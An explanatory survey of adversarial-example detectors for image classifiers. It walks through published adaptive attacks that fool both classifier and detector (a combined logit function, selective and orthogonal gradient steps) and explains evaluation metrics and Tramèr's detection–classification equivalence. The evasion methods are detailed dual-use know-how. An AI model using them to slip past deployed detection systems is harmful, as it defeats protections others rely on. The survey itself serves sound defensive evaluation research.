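A detector scores each image without changing it or the classifier, unlike a denoiser, which changes the image before the classifier labels it. If the score passes a threshold, the system rejects the image instead of using the classifier's label. A face-recognition system, for example, might ask a person to check the images it rejects.

When a defence includes a detector, an attack succeeds only if the image gets a wrong label and the detector doesn't reject it. If 90 of 100 attacked images get a wrong label and the detector rejects 81 of those 90, the attack has succeeded on nine. When the attack's loss function leaves out the detector, an image escapes detection only by chance.

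### Attacking both parts at once

In 2017, Zhitao Gong and colleagues proposed a simple detector, a second network trained to tell ordinary images from adversarial examples made to fool the classifier. Grosse and colleagues had done much the same with an extra class inside the classifier. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Gong's detector on MNIST and tested it on new adversarial examples made to fool only the classifier. It detected them with 98% accuracy.

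They then attacked the classifier and the detector together, and every attempt produced the chosen wrong label without triggering the detector. The mean L2 distance from the original images was 2.31, compared with 2.05 for attacks on the classifier alone, an increase of about 13%. On CIFAR-10, the detector increased the distance by less than 5%.

The Carlini–Wagner attack works on one set of logits, so they had to describe both networks with a single function. Let Z_F(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logits for its N classes, and M the largest of them. Let Z_D(x) be the detector's output, which is positive when it raises an alarm. The combined function needs one more logit, for a class N + 1 meaning "adversarial", that beats the others exactly when Z_D(x) is positive. If M is positive, M + Z_D(x) · M meets this condition, because it is above M when Z_D(x) is positive and below M when Z_D(x) is negative.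 This gives the function G:

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · M

Suppose there are three classes, with logits 2, 5 and 1. If the detector's output is 0.4, the fourth logit is 1.4 × 5 = 7, so G puts the image in the adversarial class. If the output is −0.4, the fourth logit is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so G gives the second class, as the classifier does. This works only if M, the largest of the classifier's logits, is positive. If M were −5, an output of 0.4 would make the fourth logit −7, and G would give an ordinary class even though the detector had flagged the image. The attacker can prevent this by adding the same constant to all the classifier's logits, which doesn't change its probabilities.

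The attack then uses G in place of the classifier's logits. Suppose the target class has a logit of 6 and the next class has 5, so the classifier is already wrong. If the detector's output is 0.5, the adversarial class has a logit of 9, and the attack continues because the target class's logit is still 3 lower. Once the detector's output falls to −0.5, the adversarial class has a logit of 3, and the attack has succeeded.

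### What the detectors had learned

A detector can do well against an oblivious attack by recognising a side effect that the attacker could easily avoid. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel's detector used principal component analysis, which breaks an image down into patterns ordered by how much they vary across the training data. On MNIST, the last patterns contributed much more to adversarial examples than to ordinary digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the picture, where the pixels of ordinary digits are nearly always exactly zero and a standard attack changes them slightly. An attack that didn't change the contribution of the last patterns evaded the detector. On CIFAR-10, where images have no blank border, Carlini and Wagner found no such difference.

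*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) attached a small network to the classifier's inner layers and trained it to recognise adversarial examples. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this detector for CIFAR-10, it detected 99% of examples from FGSM and the pixel-choosing attack. The best version they could train caught 81% of examples from their own attack, which still targeted only the classifier, but it also rejected 28% of ordinary images. They found the detector very hard to train, so its designers might have got a better result.

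Attacking G defeated this detector completely. The mean distance rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the changes were still invisible. An attacker also didn't need the detector's parameters. In a test on MNIST with two detectors trained on separate halves of the data, 84% of the examples made to evade one also evaded the other. Allowing 28% more distortion raised this to 98%.

Kernel density estimation, which Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed, checks whether an image resembles the training images of the class it has been given. If h(x) is the output of the classifier's last hidden layer and t is the predicted class, then

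density(x) = average of exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² ) over training images s of class t

where σ sets how quickly the resemblance fades with distance. The detector rejects images with a low density. It caught the Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST but could not work on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they came from.

To evade it on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added a second term to their loss:

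ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log density(x′) − q, 0 )

They set q to the median of −log density over the training images, so the term reaches zero only when the altered image looks at least as typical as half of them. The attack first found an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until the detector no longer flagged it. This raised the mean distance from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. The detector therefore gave some protection, though only on handwritten digits. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the detector, did equally well.

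### A joint attack that failed

Feinman's group also proposed a detector based on dropout, which randomly switches off units in a network. The system classifies the same image many times, with different units switched off, and measures how much the results disagree. If F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities from one run, the disagreement is

U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²

With two classes and two runs that give (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so U is 0.5. If both runs give the same probabilities, U is zero. The detector raises an alarm when U exceeds a threshold τ.

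In the oblivious test, this detector caught 75% of the Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then attacked it with the same combined function, using U(x) − τ as the detector's output, and it still caught 60% of the examples. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that the detector partly withstood an attack designed for it.

The fault was in the loss function. The detector computes U from probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude during an attack, whereas logits usually change by about one order of magnitude. So no single value of the constant c, which balances the loss against the size of the perturbation, worked throughout the search.

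Their second attempt left U out. They fixed K different choices of which units to switch off, which gave K ordinary networks, and added up the usual losses:

ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′)

Here ℓⱼ is the Carlini–Wagner loss on the j-th network. If all K networks confidently put an image in the target class, a fresh random choice will probably give it the same label. The label is then wrong and the disagreement is low, so meeting this single requirement defeats both parts of the defence. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

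The detector still made the attack harder. On MNIST, the mean L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, though the changes remained invisible. The perturbation had to work on networks the attacker had not seen, which made it about as hard to find as one that transfers between models. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten detectors they tested that they had not completely broken. The CIFAR-10 mean of 1.1 is more than twice the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench later set for that dataset, so under that limit the detector would have stopped many of these attacks.

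### How one weighted loss wastes the budget

The usual way to attack both parts is to add their losses, with a weight λ that sets how much the detector counts:

total loss = classifier's loss + λ · detector's score

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often fails. Let m be the amount by which the target class trails the leading class, so that the label is wrong once m is negative. Let d be the detector's score, with an alarm when it is positive. Compare three altered versions of one image, all within the budget:

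| Image | m | d | Result | m + d | 10m + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −6 | Label not yet changed | −5.5 | −1 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | Attack succeeds | −1 | −5.5 |
| C | −2 | 3 | Alarm | 1 | −17 |

Only image B is a successful attack. With equal weights, the attack selects A, which scores far below the alarm threshold but keeps its original label. If the label counts ten times as heavily, the attack selects C, which has the wrong label by a wide margin but raises an alarm. In both cases the attack uses its perturbation budget on a condition it has already met, which Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. No weighting selects B in this example, because B ranks above A only if the label counts more than 5.5 times as heavily as the detector's score, and above C only if it counts less than about 2.3 times as heavily. For other images some value of λ may work, but the attacker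 doesn't know it in advance, and the best value may change during the search.

Selective gradient descent works on one condition at a time. At each step, it checks the label:

- if the classifier does not yet give the target label, the step follows the gradient of the classifier's loss;
- if it does, the step follows the gradient of the detector's score.

From image A, the attack would therefore try only to change the label, and from image C only to avoid setting off the alarm. But the two gradients may conflict, so that each step towards the wrong label raises the detector's score, and the next step, which lowers the score, moves the image back towards the correct label.

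Orthogonal gradient descent chooses between the gradients in the same way, but first removes the part of the chosen gradient that affects the other condition. If a is the classifier's gradient and b is the detector's, a step on the classifier uses

a⊥ = a − (a·b / b·b) · b

Suppose the gradient of the classifier's loss is a = (1, −3) and the gradient of the detector's score is b = (1, 1). Then a·b = −2 and b·b = 2, so removing the component of a along b gives a⊥ = (1, −3) + (1, 1) = (2, −2). With a small step size s, moving against a lowers the classifier's loss by 10s but raises the detector's score by 2s. Moving against a⊥ leaves the detector's score unchanged and lowers the loss by 8s, a fifth less.

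The calculation holds only for small steps, because both gradients change as the image changes. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, a⊥ is zero and the method cannot take a step.

### Why accuracy and AUC mislead

A detector that rejects every image catches every attack, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of ordinary images that the detector wrongly rejects. Xin Li and Fuxin Li built a chain of detectors that accepted an image only if every detector in the chain did. In their own test, the first detector caught 80% of adversarial examples and rejected no ordinary images. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, it caught 62% of adversarial examples and rejected 37% of ordinary images. False positives added up along the chain, and the full chain rejected 92% of ordinary images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

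Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number. Suppose half the test images are adversarial. A detector that catches 20% of them without any false alarms has an accuracy of 60%. So does one that catches all of them but rejects 80% of ordinary images, which few people would want to use. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask designers to report, at a minimum, the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Adversarial images may also be far rarer in use than in a test. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, a detector with a 5% false positive rate raises about 50 false alarms for every adversarial image.

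Many papers report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial image a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means that the detector almost always rates the adversarial image as the more ordinary of the two.

Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at the same false positive rate. Suppose one scores 60% of adversarial images above every ordinary image and can't tell the other 40% from ordinary images. Its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and at a 5% false positive rate it catches 62% of attacks. Another detector scores every adversarial image above exactly 80% of ordinary images. Its AUC is also 0.8, but at a 5% false positive rate it catches no attacks, because the threshold is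 higher than every adversarial image's score.

Bryniarski and colleagues evaluate the whole system with SR@N, the share of all attacks that produce the chosen wrong label and raise no alarm when the detector's false positive rate is N%. If 96 of 100 attacked images get the chosen label and ten of those raise an alarm at a 5% false positive rate, SR@5 is 86%. They also report SR@50, for a detector so strict that it rejects half of all ordinary images.

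### Four detectors attacked again

Bryniarski and colleagues used selective and orthogonal steps against four detectors from leading security and machine-learning conferences. All four had seemed to withstand attack.

In the honeypot defence, by Shawn Shan and colleagues, the designer trains the network to associate certain small patterns with each label. An attack that follows the gradient towards a label tends to find one of that label's patterns, because this is the easiest route. The designer records how the network's units respond to each pattern, and the detector rejects any image that produces a similar response. The detector identified FGSM examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994.

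The other detectors were:

- dense layer analysis, in which a second network reads the activity of the classifier's later layers;
- the sensitivity inconsistency detector, which compares the classifier's answer with that of a similar classifier working on a transformed image;
- a detector borrowed from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures, which looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

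Where both attacks were run, the table gives the better result. The budgets are L-infinity limits on the 0–1 scale, and 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Detector | Success in the original paper | SR@5, budget 0.01 | SR@5, budget 0.031 | SR@50, budget 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
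| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

The attack on the honeypot defence succeeded every time, even with the smaller budget. Once the attack includes the detector's score, it no longer follows the planted pattern, because doing so would trigger the detector. The designers of the honeypot defence and of dense layer analysis checked the attacked images and confirmed that they evaded detection.

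The steganalysis result is weaker evidence against the published defence. Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote that detector, tested only its simpler set of image features, and replaced its final stage, which gradients cannot pass through, with a small neural network. Their attack therefore shows that the features are unreliable but does not test the exact published system.

Neither kind of step was always better. With the smaller budget, selective steps beat dense layer analysis 83% of the time, while orthogonal steps beat it only 37.4% of the time. Against the honeypot defence at a 50% false positive rate, orthogonal steps succeeded 93% of the time and selective steps 50.5%. An evaluator who had tried only one kind could have overestimated a detector's robustness by more than 40 percentage points. Bryniarski and colleagues discourage applying their attack without first adapting it to the defence.

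### Detectors trained against joint attacks

Designers can respond by training the detector on examples made to evade it. Metzen and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced their detector, so they had not left the detector out of their own tests. Their joint attack took a weighted sum of signs at each step:

(1 − σ) · sign(classifier's gradient) + σ · sign(gradient of the detector's loss)

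With σ = 0.3, the sign of the classifier's gradient has weight 0.7 and the sign of the detector's has weight 0.3. A pixel value therefore moves by the full step where the signs agree, and by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of a step in the classifier's direction where they disagree. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1 on the 0–255 scale, σ values of 0.3 and 0.4 brought the detector close to chance and the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

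They then trained a new detector against this attack, generating new examples throughout training with a random σ each time. Its detection accuracy stayed above 70% whatever σ the attacker chose, compared with 50% for guessing. Carlini and Wagner broke a version of Metzen's detector that they had trained on fixed examples, so their result doesn't cover the hardened version. But the hardened version was tested only against a ten-step attack with a very small budget, and even then an accuracy just above 70% means many errors.

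Metzen and colleagues also objected that access to the detector is a stronger assumption than access to the classifier. A system often has to show its users a label, but it can hide the detector's output. Hiding it protects against an attacker who needs to query the detector, but not against one who trains a substitute, as the transfer results for their own detector showed.

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) reports much stronger results for RADAR, a method that trains a detector on examples from the orthogonal attack. The tests used six network designs and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The results are averages over the six detectors, and the ImageNet tests used 50 classes.

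| Images | Training | AUC, PGD on the classifier | AUC, orthogonal attack on both | SR@5, orthogonal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.13 | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | RADAR | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.00 | 98% |
| ImageNet | RADAR | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0% |

In the rows for ordinary training, the same detectors had a perfect AUC when the attack ignored them and an AUC near zero when it didn't, so an oblivious test can be very misleading. There are reasons to doubt the results in the RADAR rows, which would be a remarkable success if they were correct.

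The attacks became less successful as the budget grew. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, SR@5 for the orthogonal attack reached 17% at some smaller budgets but was near zero at 16/255. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't get worse as the budget grows. The attack at 16/255 must therefore have missed examples that it found with a smaller budget. Its step size may be part of the reason, since each step moved a pixel value by 0.03, almost half the budget.

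Lapid and colleagues also found that the attacker's loss levelled off at a high value after a few steps. They interpreted this as robustness, but the loss would do the same if the detector had learned to mask its gradients, as classifiers do in single-step training. All their attacks used gradients, so their results can't rule this out. Theoretical work also closely links detecting adversarial examples to robust classification, so near-perfect detection at such a large budget is hard to believe without stronger tests.

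They also claim that their method doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary images, because the classifier doesn't change. This ignores the ordinary images that the detector wrongly rejects. If a classifier labels 92.4% of ordinary images correctly and the detector rejects 5% of all ordinary images, the share that are both labelled correctly and accepted could be as low as 87.4%.

### Detectors from 2026

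A more modest result for this kind of training comes from Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*. Their detector, the verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the true label from images made to fool both networks. In use, the system takes the classifier's label and asks how probable the verifier considers it:

score = 1 − verifier's probability for the classifier's label

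An image raises an alarm if this score is higher than for about 95% of ordinary images given the same label.

They attacked the verifier together with the classifier and, for each test, kept 1,000 attacked images that the classifier gave the chosen wrong label within the budget. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, the verifier accepted 57.2% of these images on CIFAR-10, 56.9% on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 51.3% on STL-10 (object photographs). Four older kinds of detector, each attacked on its own score, accepted 97% to 100%. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, removing the training against joint attacks raised the share accepted from 53.8% to 99.8%, so nearly all of the verifier's resistance came from that training.

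The verifier is therefore better than the detectors it was compared with, but it still accepts more than half of the successful attacks. Its AUC of 79.1% on CIFAR-10 makes it look considerably more secure. The protection also depends on the norm. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far used a Carlini–Wagner-style attack with an L2 limit of 3.0, the verifier accepted 95.6% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN. This limit is generous, since the largest 8/255 perturbation has an L2 size of about 1.74. The attacks had to reach a chosen label, which is harder than reaching any wrong label, and they did not include selective or orthogonal steps, so the verifier could well accept a larger share under the best possible attack.

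The same researchers had published another detector, *GraphRectify*, a month earlier (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026). It is designed for cases where a company replaces its classifier and the old detector can't read the new one's internal layers. The method keeps the core of the old detector and trains a small adapter for the new classifier. Every attack in the final evaluation targets both the classifier and the detector, so there is no oblivious-attack score for comparison. The attack's loss gives equal weight to causing a wrong label and evading the detector.

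Across all the tests, the detector's AUC was 0.877, but its accuracy at a fixed threshold was only 70.8%. The results for individual attacks are harder to explain:

| Joint attack on GraphRectify | Steps | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| Carlini–Wagner style | 40 | 0.885 |
| PGD with momentum and a shrinking step | 100 | 0.912 |

The one-step attack, FGSM, evaded the detector best, and the hundred-step attack did worst. The longer attacks may have used their perturbation budget on the classifier, whose average accuracy fell to 9%, after the label was already wrong. Selective steps would test directly for this perturbation waste. FGSM may also have fooled the classifier less often, which the detector's AUC doesn't measure. An SR@5 figure would settle this because it counts only images that fool both the classifier and the detector.

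An attack can have full access to a model and still be oblivious to the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector for models that score how well a picture matches a written phrase. The detector compares an image with many general phrases and looks for an unusual pattern in the scores. In the paper's main threat model, the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients but uses them only to change which class name the model picks. The attack's loss includes neither the general phrases nor the detector. The paper examines detector-aware attacks separately, and only those results apply to an attacker who knows about the defence.

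Grosse and colleagues tested images in batches instead of judging each one, using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test of whether two sets of images come from the same source. Carlini and Wagner found that the test could not distinguish 100 of their adversarial digits from ordinary ones, and that on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *USAD* that this test responds mainly to shifts in the average, while adversarial images differ more in their spread. The sets {−1, 1} and {−3, 3}, for example, have the same average but different spreads. USAD combines a measure of how widely the classifier's internal features spread across the batch with a measure of how they vary when random noise is added to each image. It compares the batch with a stock of ordinary images and sets its threshold so that it rejects an ordinary batch at most 5% of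 the time.

For the adaptive attack, Zhou and colleagues changed PGD to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's measurement. The table gives the share of adversarial batches detected on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255.

| Measurement | PGD, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across the batch | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
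| Both combined | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

Spread was the better measurement under ordinary PGD but the worse one under the adaptive attack, so a designer who ran only the oblivious test would have chosen the wrong one. The combination performed much better than either measurement alone. It may be hard to hide both signs at once, or the combined score may be harder to optimise, as the first attack on the dropout detector was. Running the combined detector on images made to evade only one of the measurements would help distinguish these explanations.

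An attacker can also dilute the batch with clean images. In tests with standard PGD and batches of 50 images, USAD detected 90% of batches when 60% of the images were clean, but only 35% when 80% were. An attacker who needs only one wrong label can hide a single adversarial image among many clean ones, and even when the test flags a batch, it doesn't identify which image is adversarial.

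## What theory says about claims for detectors

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector that is robust at distance ε can build from it a classifier that is robust at ε/2. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it seems, even though a detector can reject an adversarial image without working out what the original showed. The constructed classifier may be far too slow to use, but an evaluator can compare its implied accuracy with the best results for real classifiers, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly than detectors.

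### Robust risk with a reject option

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one function f, which returns either a label or ⊥, meaning "rejected", and calls the whole function a detector. Without a reject option, the robust risk at ε is 1 minus the robust accuracy. With one, and with y as the correct label of an image x,

robust risk with detection at ε = share of images x for which f(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ within ε of x has f(x̂) equal to neither y nor ⊥

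The condition f(x) ≠ y applies to the unaltered image, so rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error. Otherwise a detector that rejected everything would have zero risk. Robust accuracy with detection is 1 minus the risk. If a system mislabels 6 of 100 unaltered images and rejects another 5, and an attack gets a wrong label past the detector for 20 of the other 89, this accuracy is at most 69%.

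### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector has 80% robust accuracy with detection at ε. Tramèr's classifier takes an image x̂, which may or may not be adversarial, and labels it as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

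This classifier has at least 80% robust accuracy at ε/2. To see why, take an original image x on which the detector is robust at ε, and let the attacker move it to x̂, no more than ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search will find at least one accepted image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂. The search may return some other accepted image x′, but by the triangle inequality

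d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the detector's label for x′ is correct too. The classifier therefore succeeds on every image on which the detector was robust. It is also at least as accurate on ordinary images, because it copies the detector's label whenever there is one.

The same steps can be shown on a number line, with the original input, a cat, at 0. The detector labels points between −1 and 1 "cat", rejects points beyond that up to 4.5 on either side, and labels the rest "dog". It is therefore robust at ε = 4. An attacker with a budget of ε/2 = 2 moves the input to 1.8, which the detector rejects. The classifier then searches from −0.2 to 3.8 and answers "cat", because the only accepted points in that range lie between −0.2 and 1. An attacker with a larger budget could move the input to 2.8. The classifier would then search from 0.8 to 4.8 and might find a point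 labelled "dog".

Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits one bit as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two of the digits, the receiver gets neither codeword and knows there was an error. To correct the error, the receiver picks the nearest codeword, which works for one flipped digit (000 arrives as 010 and is corrected to 000) but not for two (000 arrives as 011 and becomes 111). In Tramèr's construction, the original image corresponds to the codeword and the adversarial image to the noisy message.

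The construction needs no extra training data, so limits on what classifiers can learn from data also apply to detectors. If no classifier trained on a certain amount of data can exceed 60% robust accuracy at ε, no detector trained on the same amount can exceed 60% at 2ε.

### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any other image within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker could move x by at most ε and get a wrong label accepted at x̂. Every image within ε/2 of x̂ would then have that wrong label, including the one halfway between x and x̂. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so no such attack exists. The proof relies on a halfway point, which always exists when distance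 is measured by a norm.

The detector is less accurate than the classifier on ordinary images because it rejects any that lie close to a class boundary. The top CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench has 93.68% accuracy on ordinary images and 73.71% at 8/255. If the second figure is exact, the converse gives a detector with 73.71% accuracy on ordinary images and 73.71% robust accuracy at 16/255. About 20% of all ordinary images would be labelled correctly by the classifier but rejected by the detector.

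Tramèr concludes that a reject option does not help robustness, "or at least, not much", but a factor of two in the budget can change robust accuracy a lot. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), networks trained against ten-step PGD had 70.34% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and 52.58% at 8/255. By the converse, a slow detector built from the 4/255 network would have about 70% robust accuracy at 8/255, nearly 18 points more than the classifier trained for that budget.

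Robust accuracy with detection also leaves out the harm done by needless rejections, because it never counts rejecting an altered image as an error, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of CCAT, a detector with 75.50% robust accuracy with detection on MNIST at an L-infinity budget of 0.4. For 99.30% of test images, some change no larger than 0.02 makes CCAT reject the image. Such changes would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop a self-driving car from reading road signs.

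Chen and colleagues extended the converse to show how a designer can address this. Suppose every image is at least 3ε/4 from the boundary. A detector that rejects everything within ε/4 of the boundary will correctly label images changed by up to ε/2, and will either label correctly or reject those changed by up to ε. Widening the rejected band to ε/2 would allow the original images to be as close as ε/2 to the boundary, but then even a tiny change could cause an image to be rejected.

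They also built a practical version, which uses PGD to look for a nearby image with a different label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it had 57.1% robust accuracy with detection under a set of adaptive attacks, compared with 50.0% for a similar network that rejected images on which it had low confidence. The implied classifier would have 57.1% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is unremarkable.

### Checking published claims

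If a detector had 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, someone could build a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. In 2022 the best known robust accuracy at 4/255, without outside training data, was about 79%. Tramèr argues that readers should be as sceptical of a claim to have built such a detector as they would be of a claim to have built such a classifier.

Classifiers have improved since then. RobustBench's leading model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. The model that scored 75.28% under AutoAttack ranks lower because an attack using BPDA reduced its score to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reports a higher figure,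 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% accuracy on ordinary images.

These figures are all for 8/255. At 4/255, the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' model should be between 74.97% and 95.76%. If accuracy fell evenly as the budget grew, it would be about 85%. By this rough estimate, a 90% claim for a detector at 8/255 still exceeds what the best classifiers achieve, but by about 5 points instead of 11.

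Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Most of their designers had not reported robust accuracy with detection, so he estimated it from the errors they did report:

robust risk with detection ≤ false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on ordinary images

This may count the same image twice, so the designers' results could imply even higher robustness. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more robust than any known at the time. The table lists eight of the detectors, with the two exceptions last.

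| Designers | Images | Budget | Implied accuracy with detection, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
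| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L-infinity, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Raghuram and colleagues' detector had a 20% false positive rate and missed 19% of attacks, and the classifier it worked with mislabelled 5% of ordinary images. Subtracting these rates from 100% leaves 56%. This implied result is so far above 10% that their attack, although adaptive, was probably weak. On MNIST they reported results for an L2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace a 3, for example, with a real 8.

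Some of these claims would still be extraordinary today. Lee and colleagues' result implies a classifier with 81% accuracy at a budget of 10/255, while Wu and colleagues' has 74.97% at the smaller budget of 8/255.

The check also applies to RADAR, the detector trained on orthogonal attacks. With a 92.4% accurate classifier, a 5% false positive rate and a 1% attack success rate at 16/255, it would have about 86% robust accuracy with detection. That implies a classifier with 86% robust accuracy at 8/255, 11 points above Wu and colleagues' model. But RADAR's designers also measured success rates of up to 17% at smaller budgets, and those attacks are allowed at 16/255 too. Counting them lowers RADAR's robust accuracy to about 70%, which no longer exceeds that of the best classifiers.

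A claim that passes the check may still be false, and how far a claim exceeds the limit does not show how weak the detector is. Grosse and colleagues' implied figure was only four points too high, yet Carlini and Wagner evaded the defence on every attempt.

Some designers could also object that they never claimed worst-case robustness. Many had tested only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr took their results as estimates of the worst case. If a designer claims only to catch those attacks, the theorem does not apply. The 14 were also not a random sample, since Tramèr chose papers whose results he could convert, and a paper that reports only AUC gives too little information to do so. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) note in *A Few Large Shifts* that detection papers often leave out the performance of the whole system.

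### Whether computation could explain the gap

The theorem cannot refute a claim about a detector, because the classifier it produces may be impossible to run. For CIFAR-10, step 2 searches a 3,072-dimensional region for an accepted image, which is generally intractable. A detector could therefore be as good as its designer says even if nobody can build an equally good classifier that runs in a reasonable time. Robust classification is presumably possible in principle anyway, since people can do it.

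Tramèr's scepticism also assumes that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computation does. If unlimited computation would not produce a much better classifier from the same data, there is reason to doubt a detector that implies such a classifier exists. He cites a proof by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues that, for one artificial task, robust classification needs more data however much computation is available. He also points out that adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is in generalising to new ones.

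Later results complicate this premise. Wu and colleagues trained one network with no generated images, which reached 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD, and another with nine generated images for every real one, which reached 73.77%. The generator had learned from CIFAR-10 too, so the improvement came from more computation on the same original data. A larger network and five times as many training epochs also raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 74.97%.

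Training with more data and compute seems to have limits. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million generated images. They used a range of smaller runs to estimate what it would take to reach human performance of about 90%. Even with unlimited data of CIFAR-10 quality, it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, a billion times as many as their best model needed. They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, partly because some attacks change what the picture shows.

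All of that computation goes into training, whereas Tramèr's classifier uses its extra computation after it receives an image. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that a defence that computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model. This shows that the premise does not always hold, but the proof relies on several strong cryptographic assumptions and belongs to an argument about generative tasks, in which many outputs can be correct. The result gives little reason to expect such a gain on CIFAR-10. Diffusion purifiers already use a lot of computation on each image, and DiffPure's robust accuracy is only about 40%.

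An earlier version of that work, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), also found that detecting adversarial inputs and answering them correctly are equivalent for classification. The equivalence fails for generative tasks. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed one, again under cryptographic assumptions, that a designer can defend by correcting the output but not by detecting the attack. Tramèr's check therefore should not be applied to chatbots or image generators without a new proof.

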